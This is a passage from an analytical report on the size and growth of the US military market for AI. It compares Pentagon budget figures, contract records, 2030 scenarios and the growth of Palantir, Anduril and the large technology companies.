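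How much this helps depends on how much military revenue the company already has. If commercial revenue fell by 30 percent and government revenue held steady, a company with Anthropic's government share, which Dubach estimates was about 2 percent of revenue in early 2026, would lose 29.4 percent of its total revenue. A company with Palantir's share would lose about 14 percent. Defence would replace the lost revenue only if the Pentagon bought much more AI during the slump, and steady demand is no reason to expect that.

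Whether the military would keep buying through the slump also depends on its cause. It could continue if lenders stopped financing data centres. But if AI turned out to be less useful than its makers had promised, military users would presumably notice, and the Pentagon would cut back along with other customers.

Defence spending also has a cycle, which follows wars and threats, as the cuts after the Cold War showed. Pejic observes that the shares of traditional arms makers slump when a war ends, and he thinks companies that also have civilian customers are safer because their commercial revenue protects them from the defence cycle. The usual argument for defence work is the reverse, that it protects a company from the commercial cycle. Both can be right, because two sources of income that fall at different times can each make up for a drop in the other.

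The best version of this argument is that military work can keep chips from sitting idle in a slump. In a boom, Larkspur gives up $21 million by serving the Army instead of a bank. In a slump, it may have no bank to serve, and the same contract brings in $15 million it would otherwise go without. But Larkspur has to prepare during the boom, including by hiring staff with security clearances, when the work looks least attractive, and treat the cost as insurance. That could justify a modest military business at a company like Anthropic, which has promised to pay for computing years ahead.

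### A difficult customer as a reference

Military users need software that works with secret data, poor connections and an enemy trying to break it. A company that satisfies them can tell banks and hospitals that its product has worked in harsher conditions than theirs. According to Dubach, the government pays for Palantir's technology and proves that it works, and commercial customers then provide the growth that justifies the share price. Pejic adds that what Palantir learns by combining battlefield data helps it combine a hospital's data, whereas Boeing can apply little of what it learns from stealth bombers to airliners.

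Sankar has made a related argument from the military's point of view. In his essay *The Defense Reformation* (2024), he wrote that Chrysler once built both cars and missiles, and he blamed much of the Pentagon's trouble in getting good technology on the later split between commercial industry and defence.

Businesses adopted the leading AI developers' models first, and the Pentagon later bought something close to the commercial product. Anthropic already has thousands of large customers, and the next one would hardly need a military reference. Such a reference is worth more to a young, little-known company, as Palantir was when the intelligence agencies first backed it.

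Proof that a defence product works may also come late. Pejic concedes that the real test comes only when someone uses the product in a war, which may happen years after the investment or never. Failures also attract more attention when the customer is prominent. Petti cites a CNN report that the US military nearly attacked a Chinese ship in 2026 because an official, with a chatbot's help, had wrongly reported that it was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran.

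### What investors will pay for

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so a contract can make shareholders richer long before it brings in much money. Dubach put Palantir's market value at about $320 billion in late February 2026, or 71 times its 2025 revenue of $4.48 billion. If investors valued new revenue at the same rate, an extra $200 million a year would add about $14 billion to the company's value. A higher share price also lets a company raise cash for data centres by selling a smaller stake.

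Military customers probably don't explain these high valuations, though. Boeing's defence business had $23.9 billion of revenue in 2024, more than five times Palantir's total, yet Palantir was worth nearly twice as much as all of Boeing. OpenAI was worth 64 times its 2025 revenue at the $840 billion valuation that Dubach cites, a multiple close to Palantir's, although he attributes only 5 percent of its revenue to government. Investors seem to have been paying for fast-growing software and AI, regardless of who bought it.

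Investors were also paying for profits expected years ahead. Palantir's shares trade at more than 220 times its yearly profit, according to Pejic, against a little over 30 for most large technology companies. Anduril does not expect a profit until 2030. Such prices can hold only if growth continues for years, and an investor who mistakes a contract's ceiling for its revenue will expect too much growth. Venture investors who praise defence work may be right, but they also hold shares that rise in value when others agree with them.

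### Baran and Sweezy on arms and surplus

An older argument explains companies' choices by the state of the whole economy. Two American Marxist economists, Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, set it out in *Monopoly Capital* (1966). They argued that large companies keep cutting costs but avoid price wars, so the economy's surplus grows. This surplus is roughly what a society can produce beyond what it needs to support its workers and replace worn-out equipment. Owners cannot consume all of it, and companies that already have spare factories have no reason to build more. Since companies stop making what nobody buys, the unused surplus appears as unemployment and idle plants.

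Something therefore has to absorb the surplus. Advertising and other sales efforts absorb a good deal of it. Governments could absorb more by building houses or hospitals, but Baran and Sweezy thought the wealthy would resist this because such spending competes with private business or weakens their position. Arms spending doesn't compete with private business, since companies don't run their own armies, and it doesn't weaken the position of the wealthy. The government would spend, in words quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, "On arms, more arms, and ever more arms."

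They described the military as an ideal customer for individual firms as well. It bought on generous terms, and its prices usually covered the cost of equipment that had no other use. Their example was Boeing, which had made a gross profit of $908 million on $11.8 billion of government contracts since 1951. That was less than 8 cents on the dollar, but Boeing had put so little of its own capital into the work that its after-tax return on that capital was 35.7 percent a year, against an average of 10.7 percent for all American manufacturers. They acknowledged that Boeing might have been unusually lucky.

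Such terms might tempt a company that is short of cash. Google Cloud earned 36 cents of operating income on each dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet has to pay for the data centres first. If the Pentagon paid for them, a much thinner margin could be attractive. The Navy's Azure order has very different terms, since Microsoft runs its own cloud and bases its prices on its commercial rates.

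A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in 1966 that big business has no single interest in arms, citing Victor Perlo's finding that about as many large companies lost from military spending as gained from it. Governments in Sweden, Germany and Britain had also spent on housing, family allowances and medicine under capitalism, which the theory could not easily explain. Baran and Sweezy themselves acknowledged limits, writing that military spending was "not a perfectly free variable", a phrase Foster and McChesney quote in *Surveillance Capitalism*. They also noted that advanced weapons created fewer jobs per dollar than tanks and trucks had.

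The theory assumes mature companies with more profit than they can usefully invest, which does not describe the firms discussed here. Alphabet and Meta now spend more on data centres and equipment than their operations bring in. Advertising, the theory's other main outlet for surplus profit, is still growing quickly at Meta.

Baran and Sweezy argued that the steam engine, the railway and the car were each big enough to absorb the economic surplus without the help of military spending. Between 1880 and 1900, railways took 40 to 50 percent of all private net investment in the United States. They excluded electricity because they thought it did less to change where people lived and worked. Whether AI would have met their standard is debatable, but data centres are clearly absorbing investment as the railways did.

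A defender could fairly reply that the theory is about the economy, not Alphabet's accounts, and that the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November must have been looking for somewhere to put their money. This suggests that a surplus may well exist, but the money went into AI, and nobody needed a weapons programme to absorb it.

Baran and Sweezy's theory predicts trouble once data-centre construction slows. If data centres then stood half empty while their owners piled up cash and began to press Congress for military orders, the theory would look much more convincing than it does now.

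## How large is the military market for AI, and how large could it become?

Nobody knows exactly how much AI the military buys. Estimates for recent years range from about $1 billion to more than $13 billion a year, mainly because people count different things.

### Why there is no single figure

The Pentagon defines AI as technology that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Toh and Ayoub point out that AI in this sense is now part of a wide range of military systems, which makes its cost hard to isolate. A drone that picks out its own targets contains AI, but most of its price probably pays for the airframe, engine and sensors. The money for software that predicts when trucks will break down may come from a maintenance budget that doesn't mention AI.

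Most AI software for military commands has no budget line of its own. Commands buy it with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training and repairs (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). Lackey has an interest here, since his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and he wants Congress to create a dedicated line for such software. Congress has a separate appropriation for software, but it is still a limited pilot. The Pentagon might spend at most $1.07 billion on software and digital pilot programmes in fiscal 2026, according to Defense One (2025).

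Public records leave out some of the Pentagon's spending on AI. Toh and Ayoub note that its intelligence agencies may classify part or all of what they spend. Some unclassified spending is missing too. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, USAspending, the database commonly used to look up federal contracts, omits a type of deal called an "other transaction agreement". The Pentagon signed about 7,400 of these in 2024, worth $18 billion. In 2021 and 2022, its inspector general found that the department did not know how many it had or what they were worth.

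Resellers also make the contract record less clear. When a small company buys Azure from Microsoft and resells it to the Navy, as G2 Ops once had a licence to do, the prime contract is in the small company's name.

### Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomous systems their own total, $13.4 billion. It looks more like a drone budget than the investment in AI and autonomy that CDO Magazine (2025) described. According to a defence official's breakdown, reported in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion, or 70 percent of the total. Vessels on the water accounted for $1.7 billion, underwater vehicles for $734 million and ground vehicles for $210 million. The software that runs these machines and lets them work together accounted for $1.2 billion,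 or 9 percent.

The five parts add up to only $13.2 billion. CDO Magazine lists another $200 million for AI and automation, which would close the gap if it belongs in the same total. Software and AI would then make up about a tenth of the request.

The Pentagon also spread its FY-26 request for autonomy funding across 348 budget lines, which averaged $38.5 million each (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). A company that wanted a large part of the autonomy budget would have had to sell to dozens of separate programmes.

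The trade publisher GovExec (2025) put the Pentagon's AI funding in fiscal 2025 at between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion. The $13.4 billion requested for 2026 is about seven times the lower figure, but part of the increase comes from a change in what the Pentagon counted. The 2026 figure includes whole drones, with $9.4 billion for aerial drones alone. The 2025 figure is too small to have included drones on anything like that scale, although the military was already buying them under other headings.

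Comparing only the software does not fix this. The $1.4 billion for software and AI in the 2026 request is less than the AI funding of 2025. But this does not mean AI spending fell, because the autonomy total leaves out AI that analyses intelligence, forecasts repairs or handles office work. A sound comparison would apply one definition to both years, which the published totals do not allow.

### Counting contracts instead

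Contract records avoid some of these problems because they show what the government has bought. Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) found in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that federal obligations for AI rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The potential value of the contracts, in effect their ceilings, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value.

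These figures are the best evidence that the market is growing very fast. But obligations came to less than 8 percent of potential value, and it is easy to confuse the two. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), for example, describes the Pentagon's $90 billion of potential value as contract spending. It also gives $355 million as the starting point for obligations, but the 966 percent rise it reports only fits the earlier figure of $675 million.

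*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by the market research firm Deltek, used a different count and found $5.6 billion of federal AI obligations over three years, including $4.0 billion for defence. That is an average of $1.9 billion a year across the government, nearly three times the total that Dawson and colleagues found for 2024. Since two counts of recent spending can differ by so much, some of the later tenfold rise, though probably not all, may come from agencies and sellers applying the AI label to work they used to call something else.

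The Bulletin added up the money by company and found that nine AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their work with the Pentagon in the last fiscal year. That was about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion, or 1.1 percent of the Pentagon's unclassified contract obligations in fiscal 2025. The total covers all of these firms' military work, so some of it may have nothing to do with AI. Lackey cites a similar share for the whole defence technology sector, less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars.

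### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google receive

Good figures exist for Palantir and Anduril, which had $903 million and $912 million of Pentagon business in fiscal 2025 by Toh and Ayoub's count. Figures for the larger technology companies are much less reliable. One source is an anonymous online table, *Consumer-facing tech companies with federal defense contracts*, with no indication of which years it covers. Another is the research group Tech Inquiry's count of contract awards between 2018 and 2022, which the anthropologist Roberto González used in 2024 in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*. The table below divides Tech Inquiry's figures by five to give a yearly average.

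| Company | Fiscal 2025 (Toh and Ayoub) | Anonymous table, years not stated | Yearly average of awards, 2018–2022 (González) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | – | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Amazon | – | $666 million | $2.0 billion |
| Google | – | $71 million | $860 million |
| Meta | – | $0 | – |
| Palantir | $903 million | $2.4 billion | – |
| Anduril | $912 million | $2.2 billion | – |

The anonymous table gives Palantir and Anduril well over twice what Toh and Ayoub found for fiscal 2025, so it probably covers several years. If so, Microsoft received much less than the listed $4.0 billion in any single year. The table also shows no defence money for Anthropic or OpenAI, although both agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon in 2025. That omission would be expected if its compiler relied on USAspending. The awards González cites are much larger, perhaps because they include contract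 ceilings or work for the intelligence agencies. Neither source gives a figure for Oracle.

The two sources' figures for Google differ by more than a factor of ten, but both are tiny relative to Alphabet's revenue, which is running at about $510 billion a year. The larger figure, $860 million a year, would be 0.17 percent of that. Alphabet takes in the smaller amount every hour and a quarter. Among the large companies, only Microsoft appears to have a substantial military business, and the Pentagon was buying Microsoft's ordinary office software long before it became interested in chatbots.

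### One cloud contract, two totals

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, which has a $9 billion ceiling, since 2022. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has awarded $1 billion under it and could spend up to $8 billion more. Dubach puts orders in its first three years at more than $3.9 billion. Both accounts were written in early 2026, so timing cannot explain the difference unless one of them contains an old figure.

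The $1 billion and $3.9 billion figures for JWCC may measure different things. The Navy's 2025 Azure order, for example, had one firm year and two optional ones, so one person could record it as $64.6 million and another as about a third of that. If the same applies across JWCC, $1 billion is closer to the money the Pentagon has committed, and $3.9 billion is closer to what the orders would be worth if the Pentagon took up every option. It is also possible that an official figure is out of date. In either case, $1 billion is the safer minimum, and the companies have not necessarily earned $3.9 billion.

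Even the larger figure is small for these companies. Spread over three years and four companies, $3.9 billion is $325 million a year for each company, roughly what Google Cloud takes in every day. The $1 billion is $83 million a year each.

The intelligence agencies have a separate cloud contract with the same four companies and IBM. Toh and Ayoub report that it may be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. If the total were $30 billion and the five shared it equally, each would get $400 million a year. Secret work on this scale would add substantially to a small company's revenue, but not to Amazon's.

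### What the money would add to growth

Meta's revenue is running at about $258 billion a year, so one percentage point of growth is about $2.6 billion. Palantir and Anduril together had $1.8 billion of Pentagon business in fiscal 2025. If Meta had taken all of it, its revenue growth would have been 0.7 percentage points higher that year. To get a similar boost the following year, it would have needed about $1.8 billion more in new military sales.

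Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion higher than in the same quarter a year before, as much as the whole fiscal 2026 request for autonomy, including drones.

AI developers are smaller, but they have grown so fast that the same comparison now applies to them. The July 2025 agreements had ceilings of up to $200 million for each developer. For Anthropic, $200 million is 0.6 percent of revenue in the year to September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in that amount in a little over a day, while OpenAI takes about two days. It was a larger share of both companies' revenue when the Pentagon signed the agreements, which is one reason commentary from 2025 can make defence work sound more important to them than it is now.

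But a start-up with $50 million of revenue would grow by 40 percent if it received even a tenth of one of those ceilings in a year.

### The request for 2027 and what Congress did with it

People who expect military AI to become a large market mostly point to future budgets, such as the request for fiscal 2027. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, 42 percent more than in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), $54.6 billion of this was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that tests drones and similar systems with special operations forces. That would have been about 240 times DAWG's 2026 budget of $225.9 million.

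Most of this money would not have bought software. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described a nearly identical sum, $53.6 billion, as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Contested logistics means getting supplies to troops while an enemy tries to stop them. If software had received 9 percent of DAWG's money, the same share as in the 2026 autonomy request, it would have received about $4.9 billion.

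The request also depended on reconciliation, an unusual route through Congress that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it would normally need. The administration put $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion into reconciliation. About $103 billion of that was for new technology such as AI, cheap autonomous systems and defences against drones, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In July the House voted for a budget plan with only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, and the Senate put off its own vote.

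On November 23 Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final budget would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Democrats have political reasons to say this, but some Republicans had also doubted for months that the $350 billion could pass.

Congress can still pay for some of this through ordinary appropriations. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, in *Defense, 2027*, has an additional $3 billion, spread across the military services. These sums are 2 and 5 percent of the $54.6 billion the administration wanted, but about 4 and 13 times what DAWG had in 2026. With the Senate's figure, a drone company could have its best year ever while an investor who had bought its shares expecting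 the full $54.6 billion lost money.

Neither bill is law. A stopgap funds the government until December 11, 2026 (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*). Until Congress replaces it, the Pentagon generally cannot begin the build-up described in the request. Hurst told Breaking Defense that he expected final decisions in the new calendar year (*With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress*, 2026).

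The Pentagon can also be slow to use money after Congress provides it. Nearly a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only about half of the law's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and companies' revenue would have come later still.

The budget is growing even without reconciliation money. The ordinary request of about $1.1 trillion, which three of the four defence committees had broadly accepted by August, is $91 billion, or about 9 percent, more than everything Congress provided in 2026 (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). A supplier that kept its share of the budget would grow at that rate, much more slowly than Meta's ad sales are growing. The case for military AI as a growth market therefore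 depends on AI taking a rising share of the budget from other spending.

A war can make that harder. The conflict with Iran drained the operations accounts that commands use to buy software, Lackey writes, and the Navy cut back training exercises and flight hours. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money. The request had no dedicated funds for AI software, and the nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". A war may well convince commanders that they need AI while leaving them less money for it that year.

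### Three scenarios for 2030

The forecast starts from a rough guess of $4 billion a year for spending on AI software, models and the cloud computing behind them. The Pentagon's $1.2 billion request for autonomy software in 2026, $1.3 billion a year of JWCC orders at Dubach's higher count and Palantir's $0.9 billion add up to $3.4 billion. The guess is rough because these figures measure different things (a request, a value of orders and a sum of obligations) and leave out classified work. Dawson and colleagues' count suggests that the true figure may be higher, which would leave less room for growth in each scenario.

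In the low scenario, spending reaches $6 billion a year by 2030. In the middle scenario it reaches $13.4 billion, the amount if the entire 2026 autonomy request had gone to software. In the high scenario it reaches $54.6 billion, the amount if Congress granted DAWG's full request every year and DAWG spent none of it on drones. In all three, spending rises by the same amount each year for four years, and all of it becomes company revenue in the year the Pentagon spends it.

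The example companies get generous shares of the new spending. A technology giant with Alphabet's revenue gets a quarter, because four companies share JWCC. An AI developer with Anthropic's revenue also gets a quarter, because the Pentagon chose four developers in 2025. A start-up with revenue of $200 million gets 2 percent.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending by 2030 | $6 billion | $13.4 billion | $54.6 billion |
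| Share of a $1.1 trillion budget | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Spending added each year | $0.5 billion | $2.35 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Growth contribution, giant ($510 billion revenue) | 0.02 points | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Growth contribution, AI developer ($68 billion revenue) | 0.2 points | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Growth contribution, start-up ($200 million revenue) | 5 points | 24 points | 127 points |

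None of the three scenarios would change the giant's growth much. Alphabet grew by 25 percent over the past year, and even the high scenario would supply about one-fortieth of that growth. For the start-up, the low scenario would be useful and the middle one could make the company a success.

The AI developer would gain 4.7 points of growth a year, which would be worth having once its commercial business matures. With OpenAI's lower revenue, the same sales would add 7.9 points. But these are first-year figures, and the contribution would halve if the developer's other revenue doubled. Anthropic's revenue is currently doubling in much less than a year. The high scenario also assumes that Congress funds DAWG's full request every year and that all the money goes to software. So far, Congress has offered a twentieth of the request.

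The Pentagon's plans for its best-known AI system suggest an outcome between the low and middle scenarios. According to Toh and Ayoub, it intends to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. This is rapid growth for a military programme, but the total is what Anthropic earned in about a week of the third quarter.

Allied governments could enlarge the market. President Trump has called on NATO members to spend 5 percent of their GDP on defence, compared with the 3.22 percent the United States would spend under the Senate committee's bill. If allies came to spend as much on AI as the Pentagon and bought it from the same American companies, every growth contribution in the table would double, to 0.2 points for the giant and 1.7 for the developer in the middle scenario. That assumption is also generous, because governments that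 want to depend less on the United States have a reason to buy from their own companies.

For the Pentagon to account for 5 percentage points of Alphabet's annual growth, Alphabet's military sales would have to rise by about $25.5 billion every year. After five years they would reach $128 billion a year, more than Lockheed Martin and RTX together had in fiscal 2025 and about a quarter of all the Pentagon's unclassified contract obligations. Alphabet would then be the largest arms contractor in the world by a wide margin.

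The best argument that all these scenarios are too low is that they treat AI as software, when AI agents may come to do work that people do now. The Pentagon could then pay for AI from its payroll, which is far larger than its software spending. The Senate's bill provides $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members. If AI took over a tenth of their work and the Pentagon paid AI companies everything it saved, those companies would receive about $20 billion a year, well above the middle scenario. An AI developer that received a quarter of that would grow nearly 2 percentage points faster each year if the change took four years.

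If AI took over office work in the military, the wages saved might not all go to AI developers. Congress sets the size of the armed forces, and a military that saves labour in its offices may prefer to move those people to units that are short of them. Competition between developers would also push the price of AI well below the wages it replaced, and the Pentagon would keep the difference. Still, the personnel budget is probably a better guide than the drone budget to whether the military market could become large for AI developers.

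## Have technology firms grown by selling to the military?

Palantir and Anduril have grown very quickly by selling to the military, but both started small and set out to sell to governments. No large technology company has a comparable record. Microsoft came closest to a big new military product with a headset for soldiers, but the Army later gave the work to Anduril.

### Where Palantir's growth came from

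Palantir began selling to US security agencies in 2008. In the second quarter of 2023, its revenue was growing at 13 percent a year, according to The Information, about half Meta's current rate. That growth rate then rose every quarter for three years. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue reached $2.31 billion, 96 percent more than a year earlier, and the company expects about $8.53 billion for the full year, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026).

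Palantir reports its American government and commercial sales separately, so readers can calculate how much each contributed to its growth. The 2025 figures below come from Palantir's *Form 8-K* (2026), and all dollar amounts are increases in revenue from the same period a year earlier.

| Customers | Added in 2025 | Growth contribution | Added in third quarter of 2026 | Growth contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
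| US government | $658 million | 23.0 points | $467 million | 39.5 points |
| US companies | $764 million | 26.7 points | $587 million | 49.7 points |
| Customers abroad | $187 million | 6.5 points | $77 million | 6.5 points |
| Total | $1.61 billion | about 56 points | $1.13 billion | about 96 points |

Companies contributed more to Palantir's growth than the US government did in both 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The share of its revenue that came from governments, including foreign ones, fell from 53.7 percent in 2025 to 49.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That was also the first quarter in which American companies paid Palantir more than the US government did.

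Still, Palantir's government sales rose 81 percent in a year, to $1.15 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Even with no growth in commercial revenue, the company would have grown by 43 percent, well ahead of Alphabet and Meta.

Palantir had already worked for the military and intelligence agencies for fifteen years when it was growing at 13 percent. Its commercial and government sales then sped up together, as it built tools on top of the new AI language models. People who see Palantir as a model for AI developers also claim that its military work won it the commercial customers, but a common cause fits that pattern better.

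The way Palantir signs up companies supports the same conclusion. An industrial materials company bought a trial for nearly $3 million in the second quarter of 2026 and then signed a deal worth $29 million a year. A sports company went from a $1.6 million trial to about $21 million a year. A customer that can test the software on its own data for a few months has less need for the Army's opinion of it. Palantir's military record may have persuaded these companies to meet with it, but its accounts could not show that.

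Palantir once had a clearly higher profit margin on government work than on commercial work, but it no longer does. In 2022 the margin was 57.9 percent in the government segment and 49.7 percent in the commercial segment, according to Stock Analysis on Net's *Reportable Segments*. By 2025 the two were almost equal, at 65.6 percent for government and 65.9 percent for commercial. These margins exclude costs that Palantir does not assign to either segment, and the company's overall operating margin in 2025 was 32 percent.

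An AI developer could not easily copy these results, because Palantir does not train large language models and can take on a large new customer without building a data centre first. Palantir's operations brought in $2.1 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent $22 million of that, about 1 percent, on capital expenditure. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow.

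Palantir also encourages its customers to depend less on the leading AI developers. On its November earnings call (transcribed in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), it said that the arms maker L3Harris had adapted an openly available model to its own data. Within 48 hours this model outperformed the leading model L3Harris had been using, and early results suggested that it cut costs by 95 percent. This is Palantir's own account of a satisfied customer, but if the case is typical, some of Palantir's military growth will come at the expense of Anthropic and OpenAI.

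This growth may slow. The total value of contracts Palantir signed in the third quarter rose only 6 percent from a year earlier, though this figure varies widely and had risen 138 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Palantir puts the remaining value of its deals at $13.4 billion, assuming customers take up every option and nobody cancels. Customers cannot cancel $4.9 billion of this, not counting contracts of a year or less.

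### Why the Pentagon's records show so much less

Palantir had about $2.4 billion of government revenue in 2025, while Toh and Ayoub found $903 million of Pentagon business for fiscal 2025. Most of the difference arises because the two figures cover different customers and different months.

| Millions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| Revenue from all governments, calendar 2025 | 2,403 |
| Less revenue from foreign governments | −548 |
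| Less the change from the calendar year to the fiscal year | −227 |
| Revenue from all US agencies, fiscal 2025 | 1,628 |
| Less Pentagon obligations in public records, fiscal 2025 | −903 |
| Unexplained | 725 |

The fiscal year starts and ends three months before the calendar year. Because the company is growing so fast, using the fiscal year replaces a strong quarter with a much weaker one and lowers the total by $227 million.

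Civilian agencies must account for a good part of the remaining $725 million. For example, Palantir runs a case-management system for the Department of Homeland Security that compiles immigration and employment records and generates lists of people to detain or deport. It also works for the Federal Aviation Administration. The public records also leave out classified work and some "other transaction" agreements.

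Palantir's recorded obligations are smaller than its revenue. A delay between obligation and revenue cannot explain this gap, because a growing contractor's obligations normally exceed its revenue, as Lockheed Martin's do. The records must therefore leave out some customers or contracts.

The Pentagon therefore supplied at least 55 percent of Palantir's US government revenue in fiscal 2025, and possibly much more. Palantir's revenue from US agencies is now rising by about $1.9 billion a year. If 55 percent of that increase is military, Palantir alone is adding about $1 billion a year, twice the amount in the low 2030 scenario for the whole military AI market, so that scenario already looks too low. For Alphabet, though, an extra $1 billion would be about 0.2 percentage points of growth.

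The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives a much smaller total for Palantir, at least $1.4 billion from the Pentagon since 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The same article cites a Brennan Center analysis in which this revenue grew by about 50 percent a year. At that rate, revenue of $903 million in 2025 would imply about $600 million in 2024 and $400 million in 2023, or $1.9 billion over those three years alone.

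### The Army agreement and the Maven Smart System

The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir replaced 75 existing contracts and has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. If the Army spent up to the ceiling, Palantir would receive an average of $1 billion a year, slightly more than the $903 million it received from the whole Pentagon in fiscal 2025. Some of that $903 million came from the other services, so Palantir's Army sales could still grow, but much of the $10 billion would have come to Palantir anyway.

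The agreement probably does make sales easier for Palantir. An Army office that wants Palantir's software can order it under terms the Army has already negotiated, while a rival has to persuade the office to start a separate purchase. The agreement covers Titan, a system that combines data about troops, tanks and weapons to help soldiers plan their next move. In the third quarter of 2026 the Army gave Palantir a contract to build eight Titan systems.

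The Army's $10 billion agreement also covers licences for the Maven Smart System, so adding it to Maven's own budget counts some of the money twice. Maven, Palantir's most important military product, combines satellite images, drone video, phone locations, social media posts, and radar and infrared readings, and gives officers AI tools to search them. The Army uses it to see the battlefield and choose targets. Google left the original project in 2018, and the military has since used the technology to find targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

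Maven shows how a military product can grow once it has a secure place in the budget. Palantir's Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to Dubach. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in November 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, in every service and many support agencies. Palantir is now working on a small computer that would let troops use Maven without a network connection.

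Spread over five years, $1.3 billion is $260 million a year, or about $2,600 for each of today's users. That is a good price for software, but the $260 million is only about 7 percent of what US agencies now pay Palantir. The expansion added roughly $164 million a year. That would have added nearly 6 percentage points to Palantir's growth in one year at its 2024 size, but would add only about 0.03 percentage points to Alphabet's at its present size.

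Palantir also does well where the Pentagon is trying to attract newcomers. Since fiscal 2023 the Pentagon has bought some technology through "commercial solutions openings", which have simpler rules and are meant to bring in companies that have never sold to it. In fiscal 2025 Palantir, an established supplier, won $27 million of unclassified obligations this way, 40 percent of the total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). The total was less than $70 million, so a single award of $19.6 million was enough to put Palantir at the top.

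### Anduril started from almost nothing

Palmer Luckey, who had made virtual-reality headsets for video games, founded Anduril in 2017 with several other technology entrepreneurs. Its Pentagon business grew from $27 million in fiscal 2019 to $912 million in fiscal 2025. According to Toh and Ayoub, its typical annual growth between 2016 and 2025 was 143 percent, the highest of the 100 contractors with the largest defence revenues.

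That 143 percent is the median, or middle value, of Anduril's yearly growth rates, and it makes the company's growth sound steadier than it was. If Anduril had grown by 143 percent every year from 2019, it would have had about $5.6 billion of Pentagon business in 2025, six times what it got. Its actual compound growth rate over those six years was about 80 percent a year. Growth was very fast in some years, especially when the sums were tiny, and ordinary in others.

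Several companies ranked near Anduril are construction firms that build military bases. Tutor Perini grew by 62 percent and Nan by 55 percent, just ahead of Palantir, which came fifth at 54 percent. Kiewit followed at 52 percent. A run of large orders can make almost any contractor, not only a technology firm, grow this fast for a while.

Toh and Ayoub also chose the 100 companies by their defence revenue in 2025, at the end of the period, so a start-up that won a contract in 2018 and failed in 2022 could not appear on the list. The list is good evidence that a small company can grow very fast by selling to the military, but not of how often that happens.

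Anduril's first big government customer was the Department of Homeland Security, not the military. In 2018 it began work on surveillance towers for the Mexican border, and more than 300 now stand there, at a cost of about $861 million. The towers run on Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors and warns agents about suspicious activity. Anduril then used Lattice in drones and other weapons. In 2024 it won work on the Air Force's autonomous fighter aircraft and on Replicator, a programme to build thousands of cheap drones.

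Anduril, like Palantir, developed one software system and sold it to several parts of the government. But Anduril's customers also want hardware, so it has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island. This makes its growth more expensive than Palantir's.

SpaceX is a larger example of the same kind. It is the youngest of the 40 largest contractors by defence revenue, and it ranks among them because the Pentagon buys its satellites. But armed forces have long bought rockets and satellites, so SpaceX's success is weak evidence that a seller of advertising or office software could do the same.

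### Microsoft's headset for soldiers

Microsoft's HoloLens headset, which lays digital images over what the wearer sees, sold mostly to engineers and designers. In 2018 the Army gave the company a prototype contract worth up to about $480 million to adapt it for combat, so that soldiers could see maps, night vision and the positions of their comrades without looking down. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy the finished product under a contract capped at about $21.9 billion over ten years, and planned for more than 120,000 headsets. Toh and Ayoub date the $22 billion award to 2018, apparently conflating the two contracts.

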